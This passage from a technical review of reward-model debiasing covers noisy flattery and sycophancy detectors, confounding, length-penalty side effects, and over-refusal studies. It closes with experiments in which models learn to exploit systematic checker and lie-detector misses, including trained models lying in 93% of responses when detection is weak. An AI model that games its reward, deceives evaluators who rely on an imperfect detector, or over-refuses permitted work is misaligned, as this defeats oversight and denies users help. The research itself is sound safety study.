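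Balancing the data doesn't solve the problem either. A developer might discard examples until confident and hesitant replies are flagged equally often, so that flag and tone no longer correlate. When Brunner and Austin balanced their simulated data this way, they still found a false effect in 919 of 1,000 datasets. The true traits remained correlated even though the labels no longer were.

An estimate can even have the wrong sign. If users slightly dislike a confident tone, with a true effect of −0.1, the regression in our example estimates +0.08, and the reward model will encourage a tone users dislike. Brunner and Austin describe a political debate that this kind of error may have affected. Early analyses of Head Start, a US education programme for disadvantaged children, suggested that its summer version harmed children's test results, even after controlling for socioeconomic status. Critics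 pointed out that the measure of socioeconomic status was noisy. Later analyses that accounted for this noise ruled out a harmful effect, although researchers still disagreed about whether the programme had helped.

### When imperfect adjustment is better than none

In the linear example, s always lies between 0 and 1, so adjusting for the score brings tone's credit closer to the truth. Epidemiologists have long assumed that something similar holds in general. Zhang and Lee (2024), in *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder*, trace this view to Greenland (1980) and review later proofs of special cases. Ogburn and VanderWeele (2012) proved it for a yes-or-no confounder with a yes-or-no measure. Applied to flattery, their result requires that the measure's errors be random and that flattery affect approval in the same direction for confident and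 hesitant replies.

In 2013, Ogburn and VanderWeele extended the result to confounders with several ordered levels, such as no flattery, mild flattery and gushing flattery. The extension requires an extra assumption, which they call tapering, that the measure is less likely to confuse levels that are further apart.

Zhang and Lee's own condition covers both ordered levels and continuous traits. For the effect of a confident tone on approval, it requires that:

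- the detector's errors are random;
- as flattery increases, approval either never falls or never rises, for confident and hesitant replies alike;
- as flattery increases, the share of confident replies also moves in only one direction;
- a higher score always makes high levels of flattery more likely, both overall and within each tone.

The adjusted estimate then lies between the unadjusted estimate and the true effect. The last requirement holds automatically for a yes-or-no trait if the flag is better than chance. It also holds for a continuous trait that the developer divides into bands, and for scores with normal or Laplace errors. Zhang and Lee's proof for added noise doesn't cover the heavy-tailed errors discussed in the previous section.

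A developer can test part of this without gold labels. If the requirements hold, the share of confident replies and the approval rate within each tone should never fall as the flattery score rises (or never rise, if flattery has the opposite effect). A clear violation means that at least one requirement fails, but passing the test doesn't prove that they all hold. Errors that depend on tone violate the first requirement. The next section covers detectors that react to harmless features.

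### When adjustment makes the estimate worse

Adjustment can do harm if users like a little flattery but not a lot. Suppose the three levels below are equally common, tone has no effect on approval, and the detector recognises only gushing flattery.

| Flattery | Share of replies with a confident tone | Approval | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0 | No |
| Mild | 50% | 1 | No |
| Gushing | 80% | 0 | Yes |

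Without adjustment, confident and hesitant replies have the same average approval, 0.33, so tone correctly gets no credit. The detector identifies gushing flattery without error but does not distinguish mild flattery from none. Among unflagged replies, the confident ones contain more mild flattery, so their average approval is 0.71, compared with 0.38 for the hesitant ones. Adjusting for the flag therefore gives tone a credit of 0.22.

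Zhang and Lee examined counterexamples by Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in which splitting a continuous confounder into two groups failed to reduce bias. In all of them, as in this table, the confounder's effect on the outcome or the treatment changed direction.

Adjustment can also fail when both effects go in one direction, if the detector confuses distant levels. Suppose only gushing flattery earns approval, and 10% of replies with no flattery are confident, compared with 80% of those with mild flattery and 90% of those with gushing flattery. If the detector flags mild flattery but classifies gushing flattery as sincere enthusiasm, adjustment raises tone's false credit from 0.42 to 0.53. Zhang and Lee's theorem doesn't apply to measures of traits with unordered categories, such as flattery of a user's work, taste or character.

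A third kind of failure occurs when two biases had cancelled each other out. Suppose that confident replies flatter more, which users like, and also contain more factual mistakes, which they dislike. Let tone have a correlation of 0.5 with each, and let flattery raise approval by 1 per unit and mistakes lower it by 1. If flattery and mistakes are unrelated, tone gets a credit of zero without adjustment, which is correct. Adjusting for flattery alone, with a reliability of 0.70, changes this to −0.42. A perfect flattery detector would make it even worse, at −0.67, since it would remove all of one bias and leave the other untouched. (The examples in this subsection are illustrative calculations.)

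Developers who remove biases from a reward model one at a time run this risk. They need to check how each correction affects the model's other behaviour, even if the correction was accurate.

### Attempts to remove length preferences

Length is a useful test case because a program can count words or tokens without error, so a noisy measure can't cause residual confounding. Adjusting for length still often has unexpected results.

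Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a reward model, with a penalty for each token and four runs per setting. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of free-form factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the length penalty did not cause these changes. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that once the policy can no longer gain reward from length, it shifts to a correlated trait. One reason may be that a length penalty discourages cautious qualifications, which take up space.

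How the developer estimates the effect of length also matters. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method that estimates the relationship between length and reward across a whole dataset and subtracts it. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, the method reduced the average strength of the correlation across five reward models from 0.32 to 0.04. But among replies to the same prompt, the four newer reward models gave shorter replies higher rewards after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO compare replies to the same prompt, so the correlation within each prompt is the one that affects the policy.

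Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found similar overcorrection in reward models whose developers had curated the training data to avoid a preference for long replies. Several of these models penalised length so much that they chose a short wrong answer over a correct one more often when the correct answer was long than when it was short. Fein and colleagues had more success when they compared long and short correct answers to find a direction in the reward model's internal activations, then removed that direction. In best-of-64 selection on AlpacaEval, this reduced the average strength of the within-prompt correlation between length and reward from 0.10 to 0.04. It also improved the length-adjusted quality of the selected replies for four of the five reward models.

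### Attempts to remove sycophancy

The same method did not work for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues selected questions that a reward model could answer correctly, then added a user's suggestion to each. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models preferred it to the correct answer 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce these errors without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. This resembles the case where r is large in the formula, and little of the score's variation separates the trait from the legitimate feature.

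*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) divides sycophancy into two failures, giving in to social pressure and ignoring evidence, and penalizes each separately. This avoids treating every agreement as the same trait. The paper presents the work as a controlled case study and does not claim to eliminate sycophancy in general.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built a reward model whose treatment of sycophancy can be inspected. They turned Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models into 329 scoring criteria and used 89 of them. Each of three language models scored candidate replies on every criterion used and ranked the replies according to the principles. A separate regression for each model then estimated how much each criterion contributed to the rankings. Although the principles discourage sycophancy, its coefficient was positive for Gemma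 3 12B. It was close to zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B.

Gaebler and colleagues interpret the positive coefficient on sycophancy as an unintended incentive. They may be right, but a regression on 89 noisy scores can also attribute the effect of one criterion to another. If sycophantic replies also tend to be warm or clear, and the grader measures those qualities badly, the coefficient on sycophancy could be positive even if the ranking model didn't favour sycophancy. Constraining the coefficients on undesirable traits to be zero or negative led to similar results after training.

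Gaebler and colleagues measure sycophancy more carefully than a simple check for praise would. Their grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a new reply, and compares the judgements in the two replies. They penalised this score when choosing the best reply from each pool of candidates, then trained the models on the chosen replies. The models became much less likely to rate a text more highly because the user liked it. This also held for arguments, although the training data contained only poems and mathematical solutions.

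Some sycophancy remained even when Gaebler and colleagues prioritised minimising the score above all else. They attribute part of this to imprecise grading and suggest averaging several grading passes. Averaging would reduce only the errors that vary between passes.

A separate experiment tested whether a bias could be kept out of the reward without measuring it. Job recommendation data was altered so that it increasingly favoured gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models passed this bias on to the policy, but a reward model restricted to the scoring criteria mostly did not. Its criteria could record that a reply treated men and women differently, but not which of them it favoured. In the formula, this works if the remaining features correlate weakly with the bias, because r is then small, and so even the unadjusted credit, γr, is small. The method would be less suitable for flattery, which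 probably correlates with features that a reward model needs, such as warmth.

### How accurate the trait measures are

A developer needs to know the reliability of its trait measure to work out s for a published method, but studies of sycophancy in reward models give little information about reliability. Gaebler and colleagues identify grading errors as a cause of the remaining sycophancy, but their main text gives no error rate for the grader. Fein and colleagues judge the directions they remove mainly by how the rewards change, not by how accurately the directions detect a trait. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) alters the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with an unwanted feature. These neurons are also imperfect measures, so a developer would need to know their reliability too.

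Other experiments avoid measurement error by planting the trait. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) adds a sycophantic phrase to part of a preference dataset, and *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) uses the phrase "Yes, you are right." In the second paper's hardest test, an ordinary reward model was 47% accurate, slightly worse than a random one at 49%. Planted phrases let researchers compare a corrected reward model with one trained on clean data. But because the researchers know exactly which replies contain the phrase, these tests don't show how well a correction works with a judge that makes mistakes.

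Knowing the reliability would not be enough to show that a correction worked. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed dataset can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or removes too much, even if the developer knows the true reward of every reply in the dataset. The outcome also depends on the policy, which may produce replies unlike those in the dataset. Developers therefore need to train or select with the corrected reward, then measure the quality of the resulting replies and any other traits that might have changed.

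Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for removing biases from preference learning and found none supported by all of this evidence. With five of them, true reward fell in at least one setting, and two of these cases emerged only when Lamparth and colleagues re-evaluated the methods. Evaluations of twelve others reported better results from the trained or selected outputs, but didn't measure enough other traits to rule out that the bias had moved. Evaluations of the remaining thirteen didn't measure the effect on true reward in such outputs.

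## How suppression spreads to harmless behaviour

Training against flattery can also change traits the developer wanted to keep, such as warmth. One possible cause is that the detector reacts to warmth as well as flattery. Another is that the model's warm replies tend to flatter more than its cold ones, so training it to avoid flattery makes it colder even if the detector is perfect.

### One formula for both causes

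Suppose we rate every reply on flattery and warmth, and that the ratings of the reference model's replies to a prompt have a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ. The reward multiplies each rating by a weight and adds the results. If c is the list of weights and x the list of ratings, the reward is c·x. A penalty of 1 on each unit of a perfect flattery score, for instance, means that c = (−1, 0). If the KL penalty has weight β, the best policy follows in three steps:

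1. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each reply by exp(c·x/β) and rescales, as before.
2. The logarithm of a normal density is quadratic in x, and this factor adds a linear term to it.
3. Completing the square gives another normal distribution with the same covariance, but with its mean shifted by Σc/β.

If both ratings have a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is r and β = 1, the shifts are

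change in flattery = flattery weight + r × warmth weight,

change in warmth = warmth weight + r × flattery weight.

| What the reward contains | Correlation | Change in flattery | Change in warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on a perfect flattery score | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Penalty on a score that also counts half of warmth | 0.5 | −1.25 | −1 |
| Penalty on a score that also counts half of warmth | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
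| Penalty on a perfect flattery score, bonus of 0.5 for warmth | 0.5 | −0.75 | 0 |

In the second row, half of the lost warmth comes from the correlation and half from the detector. The faulty score also reduces flattery more than a perfect one would, so a developer who measured only flattery would prefer it.

The first and third rows have the same outcome but different causes, so the developer can't identify the cause from the shifts alone. A better test is to compare the detector's scores for warm and cold replies that have the same gold label for flattery. If the warm ones score higher, the detector probably reacts to warmth. Noisy gold labels can produce the same pattern, though, because the warm replies may then be more flattering than their labels indicate.

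A better detector would solve the problem in the third row but not in the first. If the traits really are correlated, the developer has to reward warmth separately, and this costs some of the reduction in flattery. A bonus that keeps warmth constant leaves 1 − r² of the reduction, or 75% at a correlation of 0.5 but only 19% at 0.9. The developer would also need a measure of warmth that doesn't react to flattery. (These are illustrative calculations, and real training may stop well before it reaches the best policy.)

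### Bias created by adjustment

A flattery score that also rises with warmth causes errors when the developer uses it to adjust preference data. Suppose each unit of flattery raises approval by 1, warmth has no effect on approval, and the score equals flattery plus half of warmth. Flattery is then the score minus half of warmth, so a regression of approval on the score and warmth gives warmth a coefficient of −0.5. The reward model would discourage warmth although users don't mind it. If warmth and flattery are uncorrelated, the unadjusted data would have given warmth the correct coefficient of zero.

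According to Schomaker, a variable is a collider on a path if arrows enter it from both sides, and holding it fixed opens a path that was closed. Here the score is a collider on the path warmth → score ← flattery → approval. Among replies with the same score, the warmer ones must flatter less, so users approve of them less. If the score measured flattery perfectly, warmth would not affect it, and adjusting for the score would do no harm.

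Adjusting for the flattery score can give warmth negative credit even if the score doesn't react to warmth itself. For example, a judge might give higher scores in informal conversations, where replies are also warmer. It might also give higher scores when the user's plan is good, because it mistakes deserved praise for flattery, and users with good plans are more likely to approve of the reply. Warmth and approval then have separate causes, informality and plan quality, which both affect the score. If the score has a correlation of 0.5 with both warmth and approval, adjusting for it gives warmth a credit of −0.33, even if warmth and approval are unrelated. Epidemiologists call this M-bias, after the shape of its causal diagram.

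Schomaker gives a medical example of collider bias. Researchers in several studies concluded that women who smoked more had a lower risk of pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy. They had adjusted for the week of delivery, which depends on both the health of the placenta and characteristics of the mother associated with smoking. That adjustment may explain at least part of the surprising result.

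Even if the score's errors are random, some harmless features are more at risk than others. Dalal, Horng and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding*, derive a formula for the bias that remains after adjusting for a noisy measure of a confounder. For flattery, it is

false credit = effect of flattery × error variance of the score × (slope / unexplained variance).

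The slope comes from a regression of the harmless feature on the flattery score, and the unexplained variance is the part of the feature's variance that the score doesn't predict. The formula gives the worthless confident tone the same false credit as in the previous section. With a reliability of 0.70, the ratio in brackets rises from 0.42 at a correlation of 0.5 to 1.01 at 0.8.

The developer can calculate this ratio without gold labels and use it to rank harmless features by risk. Dalal and colleagues use it to compare studies of smoking from different periods. In US survey data, age, race, education and poverty were better predictors of smoking among men in 2015–16 than in 1971–74 (AUC 0.70 versus 0.61). They conclude that when smoking's effect on lung cancer is estimated from recent data, the estimates are more sensitive to unmeasured confounding. The formula assumes that the score's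 errors are unrelated to the harmless feature, so it doesn't cover a detector that reacts to warmth.

Reweighting the data instead of running a regression doesn't avoid the problem. *Sensitivity analysis for bias due to a misclassfied confounding variable* (Nab, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019) shows that with a yes-or-no confounder, both methods err in the same direction, though not always by the same amount. Suppose the example classifier checks a set of replies, 20% of which are flattering, and that 80% of the flattering replies are warm, compared with 40% of the rest. If flattery raises approval by 1, we calculate that the amount wrongly credited to warmth is 0.26 without adjustment, 0.15 with regression and 0.16 with reweighting.

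### Whether warmth and sycophancy go together in models

Since Σ is symmetric, if penalising flattery makes a model colder, rewarding warmth should make it flatter more. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested something similar by fine-tuning five models on real chat replies rewritten in a warmer style, then asking them factual and medical questions. The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models' on plain questions, and 11 points higher when the user had stated a false belief.

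The warmer style included validating language, so the model may have learned some sycophancy directly from the training data. We therefore can't tell how much of the effect comes from a correlation between separate traits.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold rewrites of the same replies. These models' error rates changed by between a 3-point rise and a 13-point fall, so fine-tuning alone is unlikely to have caused the warm models' errors. But greater accuracy did not always mean less sycophancy. According to the study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), cold training raised Llama-70B's accuracy from 78.3% to 85.4% on plain questions and from 71.8% to 77.7% when users stated a false belief. A false belief therefore lowered the original model's accuracy by 6.5 points and the cold model's by 7.7. At least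 for this model, becoming colder didn't reduce the influence of false beliefs, so the formula's symmetry is only a rough guide.

### Models that stop accepting corrections

A model that always keeps its answer will never give in to a user who is wrong, but it will also ignore users who are right. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured both behaviours in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. When a model's first answer was correct, they suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. When its first answer was wrong, they gave it evidence for the correct one, either as a reference note or as the user's own claim.

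They then trained four small models to keep their correct answers under pressure, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points.

| Dataset | Abandons a correct answer | Accepts a correcting note | Accepts the same evidence from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
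| PopQA (lesser-known facts) | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| EX-FEVER (fact checking) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| AQuA (mathematics) | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |

On AQuA, the evidence was a worked solution written by a person. When the user presented such a solution, the model corrected itself in about 78% of cases before training. After training, this rate fell by 53 points, to about 25%.

The training reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of four models and four datasets. In nine of those 12, the model also became less willing to accept at least one kind of evidence, though some of these drops were only 1 to 3 points. The remaining four combinations all involved Qwen3-8B, which rarely yielded before training and yielded more often afterwards.

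The training data may explain part of the damage. It contained only cases in which the model should have kept its answer, so a model could do well by learning never to change its answer. Ma and colleagues also trained on a mix of these cases and cases in which the model should have changed its answer. On EX-FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B then yielded 26.4 points less often and accepted evidence 0.9 to 9.7 points more often. But in 7 of the 16 combinations, joint training failed to improve both behaviours. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same neurons and attention heads drive both, which suggests that better training data would not fully separate them.

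The same pattern appears in larger models. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, asked four frontier models multiple-choice questions and added a claim that contradicted the model's usual answer. The claim was correct half the time. When it came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. When it came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time and Sonnet 5 adopted it 98% of the time. A test of sycophancy alone would favour Opus 5 and miss how rarely it adopts claims from trustworthy sources.

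Shapira, Cheng and Orgad also tried system prompts that warned against deferring to the user and did not mention other sources. The models deferred less to the user, but they also became less willing to believe other sources. Across the frontier models and prompts, the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87. A similar instruction had uneven effects in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), where some models were more likely than others to abandon correct answers after receiving it.

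These results concern factual agreement and may not apply to flattery. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad disabled parts that supported deference on factual questions in two smaller models, and found no consistent effect on excessive praise for users' work or validation of users' moral views. A developer may therefore be able to reduce flattery without making a model stubborn about facts, but would need to test both.

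### Over-refusal

Models trained to refuse harmful requests often start refusing harmless ones that resemble them, such as "How to kill a python process". Researchers call this over-refusal. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), three models learned from 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The two larger models then refused more than 90% of harmful requests, and the smallest about 75%. But they also refused more than 20% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

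Lu and colleagues explain this with an approximation for how training on one prompt, x, affects another, x′:

change in the probability of refusing x′ ∝ K(x′, x).

K between two prompts is large if the same parameter changes affect the model's answers to both. K plays a similar role to Σ, but it describes how the network generalises between prompts rather than which features occur together in its replies. Lu and colleagues found that K between harmful and harmful-sounding prompts stayed high throughout training, so correct labels didn't stop refusals from spreading. They added a stage before safety training that teaches the model to represent the two kinds of prompt differently, and they report that this reduces over-refusal with little loss of safety or general ability.

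Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, traced over-refusal to harmless parts of the harmful training prompts. For example, a request for help with making a fake testimonial video contains the harmless phrases "can you help me" and "create a video". They removed the harmful intent from such prompts and tested the harmless versions on a Llama 3 model modified not to refuse. The model refused 4% of them before safety training and all of them after training on refusals alone. Mixing ordinary harmless examples into the training reduced this only to 71%.

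They then replaced about 22,000 ordinary harmless examples with 248 that resembled the harmful prompts. The table shows how often the model refused different kinds of request.

| Request | Before safety training | Ordinary harmless examples | Matched harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM-8K) | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Database queries (SQL-1K) | 1% | 99% | 5% |
| General requests (Koala) | 5% | 57% | 21% |
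| Harmless but harmful-sounding (OrBench-H) | 17% | 100% | 59% |
| Harmful (SorryBench) | 14% | 99% | 92% |

The matched examples broke the link between harmless wording and refusal in the training data. They did not remove over-refusal completely, and the model became slightly less safe. The very high refusal rates in the middle column probably result from an unusually harsh training set-up, since Lu and colleagues found much less over-refusal. Xue and colleagues also identified refusals by searching for typical phrases, which can misclassify replies.

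*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the refusal statement in a training example from the accompanying explanation, and finds that the statement itself contributes significantly to false refusals.

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 has among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, and that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have very low rates on prompts related to its usage policy. But a separate safeguard may still block harmless requests, and retraining the model wouldn't fix the safeguard's errors. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 handed about 8% of benchmark tasks, mostly science questions, to an older model. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

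Another option is to change what the training penalises. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* (2025) describes training GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer that is still safe, instead of deciding from the request alone whether to refuse. For example, a question about the energy needed to ignite a firework could come from someone planning a display or building a bomb. OpenAI reports that safe-completion training improved both safety and helpfulness compared with refusal-based training.

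### Erasing a trait from activations

Instead of changing the reward, a developer can try to remove flattery from the model's internal activations. The usual method is to train a linear probe to predict the trait, then remove the direction the probe uses. Kumar, Tan and Sharma showed in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) that this can fail even under favourable conditions. A probe tends to use other features that correlate with the concept, even when the concept's own features would give perfect accuracy. Removing the probe's direction can therefore leave part of the concept in place and destroy useful features.

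A small example shows how this happens. Suppose a model's activations contain one coordinate for flattery and one for warmth, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that the two have a correlation of 0.5. The table shows how much of each trait's variance a new linear probe could still explain after one direction has gone. (These are illustrative calculations.)

| Direction removed | Flattery still predictable | Warmth still predictable |
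|---|---|---|
| Flattery only | 25% | 100% |
| Flattery plus half of warmth | 0% | 75% |
| Flattery and warmth equally | 25% | 25% |

Removing exactly the flattery coordinate preserves warmth, but a new probe can still partly predict flattery from warmth. If the developer repeats the procedure until no probe can predict flattery, the second round deletes warmth entirely. The edit in the middle row makes flattery unpredictable in one step and removes only a quarter of the variance in warmth. The edit in the last row, which uses a probe that relies too much on warmth, does three times as much damage to warmth and removes less of the flattery.

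A probe can also learn the wording of its training examples instead of the trait. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad trained one to recognise factual sycophancy in two models. It was more than 99% accurate on new questions and close paraphrases, but only 51% accurate when users challenged an answer after the model had given it. The probe still ranked replies better than chance there, with an AUC of about 0.8, so much of the error came from its threshold.

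Newer methods try to protect useful features explicitly. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad gave each weight in a model two scores, one for how much removing it should suppress sycophancy and one for how much removing it should disturb ordinary question answering and instruction following. They excluded the weights with the highest disturbance scores and set 1,000 of the others to zero. The table compares this pruning with other methods on Llama-3.1-8B, including activation steering, which shifts the model's activations in a chosen direction while it answers.

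| Method | Gives in to the user | Accuracy on MMLU | Accuracy on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 57% | 62% |
| Pruning | 38% | 58% | 62% |
| Activation steering | 55% | 45% | 22% |
| Prompt asking the model to reflect | 22% | 36% | 37% |
| Prompt asking the model to be assertive | 43% | 55% | 54% |

Pruning reduced sycophancy without lowering accuracy on these two general tests, but it made the model less responsive to corrections. After pruning, false claims by the user shifted the log-odds towards the claimed answer 35% less. Correct claims by a reliable source, on questions the model had first got wrong, shifted them 53% less. In Qwen2.5-7B, the reductions were 42% and 25%.

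Mislabelled examples can't easily explain this, because every example used to select the weights for removal showed the model giving in to a user. But none of the examples of behaviour to protect showed the model accepting a correction from a reliable source. When the researchers selected weights again using only claims from reliable sources, some correct and some false, about a third of the 1,000 weights matched the original selection, compared with 70–85% when they repeated that selection with different examples. Some weights therefore seem to contribute both to giving in to users and to accepting reliable corrections, and protecting all of them would limit how much pruning can reduce sycophancy.

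Ma and colleagues tried to separate yielding to pressure from accepting evidence in activation steering. They estimated a direction for each behaviour and made the two directions orthogonal before steering. On TruthfulQA, this made the intervention modestly more selective, though the gains varied between models.

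## Errors the model can learn to exploit

The penalty formulas assumed that the detector's errors are random. If the errors are systematic, a model can learn which kinds of flattery the detector misses and produce more of them. Training can then increase the trait even though the detector is accurate enough on average to suppress it.

### Why a model can exploit only predictable misses

Suppose that 160 of the 200 flattering replies in the two-by-two table gush and the other 40 are milder. The example classifier flags 95% of the gushing replies and 20% of the mild ones. It still catches 160 of the 200, so its TPR is 0.80 and its J is 0.70, as before. Flattery adds a bonus of b = 1 to the reward, and each flag subtracts k = 2. The table shows the average reward for each kind of reply.

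| Reply | Misses are random | Misses fall mostly on mild flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Gushing | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Mildly flattering | −0.6 | +0.6 |

If the classifier misses one flattering reply in five at random, the update after a miss makes similar replies more likely, but the updates from the four flagged replies outweigh it. Nothing about a reply predicts whether the classifier will miss it, so the model can learn only that flattery gets a lower reward on average than plain replies. If most of the misses are mild flattery, mild flattery gets a higher reward than a plain reply, and the model learns to flatter mildly.

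Applying the KL formula to each style separately gives the final rate of flattery, starting from 20%.

| Weight on the KL penalty, β | Misses are random | Misses fall mostly on mild flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 99% |

Optimising harder reduces flattery in the first case and increases it in the second. The condition J > b/k has to hold for every style the model can produce, not just on average. Here the threshold is 0.5, and J is 0.85 for gushing flattery but only 0.10 for mild flattery. With β = 0.5, the overall TPR falls from 0.80 to 0.32 during training, because most of the remaining flattery is mild. If flattery earned no bonus, training would reduce both styles, since J is positive for each. (These are illustrative calculations.)

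A classifier usually gives the same verdict each time it sees the same text, so its misses aren't literally coin flips. For training purposes, a miss is random if the model can't learn any pattern that predicts it. Memorising one reply that escaped doesn't help with a new prompt. The model also has to produce the missed style now and then, because reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model tries. Gupta and Joshi therefore call an error exploitable only if the model can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce it. (Heavy-tailed errors are a separate problem, since they can mislead strong selection even if nothing predicts them.)

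Some systematic errors depend on the prompt, which the model doesn't choose. If the classifier misses most flattery in German, the model can learn to flatter German speakers. But as long as it answers in the user's language, it can't exploit this error in English conversations, so the direct damage is limited to German ones.

Predictable false alarms usually do less harm than predictable misses. A model that loses reward whenever it writes "excellent" can learn to avoid the word. This slightly changes its harmless behaviour, but the false alarm then stops affecting training.

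### Controlled experiments with faulty checkers

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares random and systematic errors directly. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers, starting with a perfect checker and then adding one kind of error at a time. A wrong answer that earns the reward corresponds to a flattering reply that is not flagged.

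| Error added to the checker | Result of training |
|---|---|
| Random errors of either kind | Slower learning, with similar final accuracy in most cases |
| Rejects right answers that have a certain feature | Slower learning, with similar final accuracy |
| Accepts wrong answers that have a certain feature | Accuracy stops improving too early, or collapses |

Gupta and Joshi report that a model trained with a perfect checker solved 85.6% of problems. With one exploitable error in the checker, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, and with another it fell to 0.6%. Wrongly rejecting right answers usually did less harm, but there were exceptions. Randomly rejecting half the right answers lowered OLMo3-7B's final accuracy, and accuracy also levelled off early when the checker wrongly rejected answers across a whole domain.

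The damage from checker errors depended on how much extra reward the exploitable feature earned and how often the model's answers had that feature before training. The model did not exploit an error that occurred only half the time, because the extra reward was too small. The checker's initial error rate did not predict the damage. Training sometimes collapsed even though the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start, and one checker did less harm than another with a lower error rate.

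Error rates can also change quickly during training. In one run that levelled off, the share of wrong answers that earned the reward rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then got the same reward, so the model had little left to learn from. Accuracy collapsed when the habit that earned the false reward also interfered with the arithmetic.

Egashira and colleagues planted simple errors, and natural errors may be harder to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies a widely used set of programming tests that consistently accepts some wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that these errors inflated the reward during training by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2. The amount of wrongly accepted code did not grow over 800 steps. Each error was specific to certain tasks, so the model could not exploit it on others.

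Errors made by language-model judges are often easier to exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which training against a judge collapsed in 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems. In another experiment, researchers planted eight biases in judges. Models learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. One successful training run is therefore weak evidence that models won't learn to exploit a detector's errors.

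### A lie detector that decides which labels get expert review

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tests whether training with an imperfect lie detector makes a model honest. Cundy and Gleave built a dataset, DolusChat, of about 65,000 examples. Each gives an assistant some facts and a user's question, followed by a truthful response and a deceptive one. In one, an internal log records that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened. They count a response as deceptive if it directly contradicts the facts provided.

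Their method assumes that cheap labellers prefer a lie to the truth unless someone points out the lie. It works as follows:

1. Experts label 5% of the data, and the developer uses these labels to train a probe on the activations of the original model.
2. The probe checks the remaining responses. Experts review the ones it flags, and cheap labellers judge the rest.
3. A missed lie gets a reward of 2, a truthful response 1 and a caught lie −1. These rewards determine how likely each response is to win the comparison. A missed lie beats the truth 73% of the time, and a caught lie 12% of the time.
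4. The developer fine-tunes the model on the winning responses, which produces a reference model, then trains it further on the comparisons.

Cundy and Gleave simulated the labellers with these fixed probabilities. They used the detector only for labelling, so the trained model never received the detector's scores directly. Most experiments used Llama-3.1-8B.

If the detector's misses were random, the average reward for a lie would be

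2 × (1 − TPR) − 1 × TPR = 2 − 3 × TPR.

A truthful response receives a reward of 1 even if the detector flags it, because the expert recognises that it is true. Lying therefore has a lower expected reward than telling the truth when the TPR exceeds 1/3. This is the condition J > b/k with b = 1 and k = 3, except that the FPR no longer matters.

The training methods see comparisons and not the rewards themselves, which raises the break-even point slightly. The lie wins a share

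0.73 × (1 − TPR) + 0.12 × TPR

of comparisons, and this falls below half when the TPR exceeds about 0.38. (Both thresholds are illustrative calculations.)

Cundy and Gleave trained models with two methods, GRPO and DPO. GRPO is on-policy: the model writes new responses during training, and a reward model learned from the comparisons scores them. DPO is off-policy and learns directly from the existing pairs. The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on 100 prompts. The third column is calculated from the formula above.

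| Method | TPR during labelling | Comparisons won by the lie | Responses that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |

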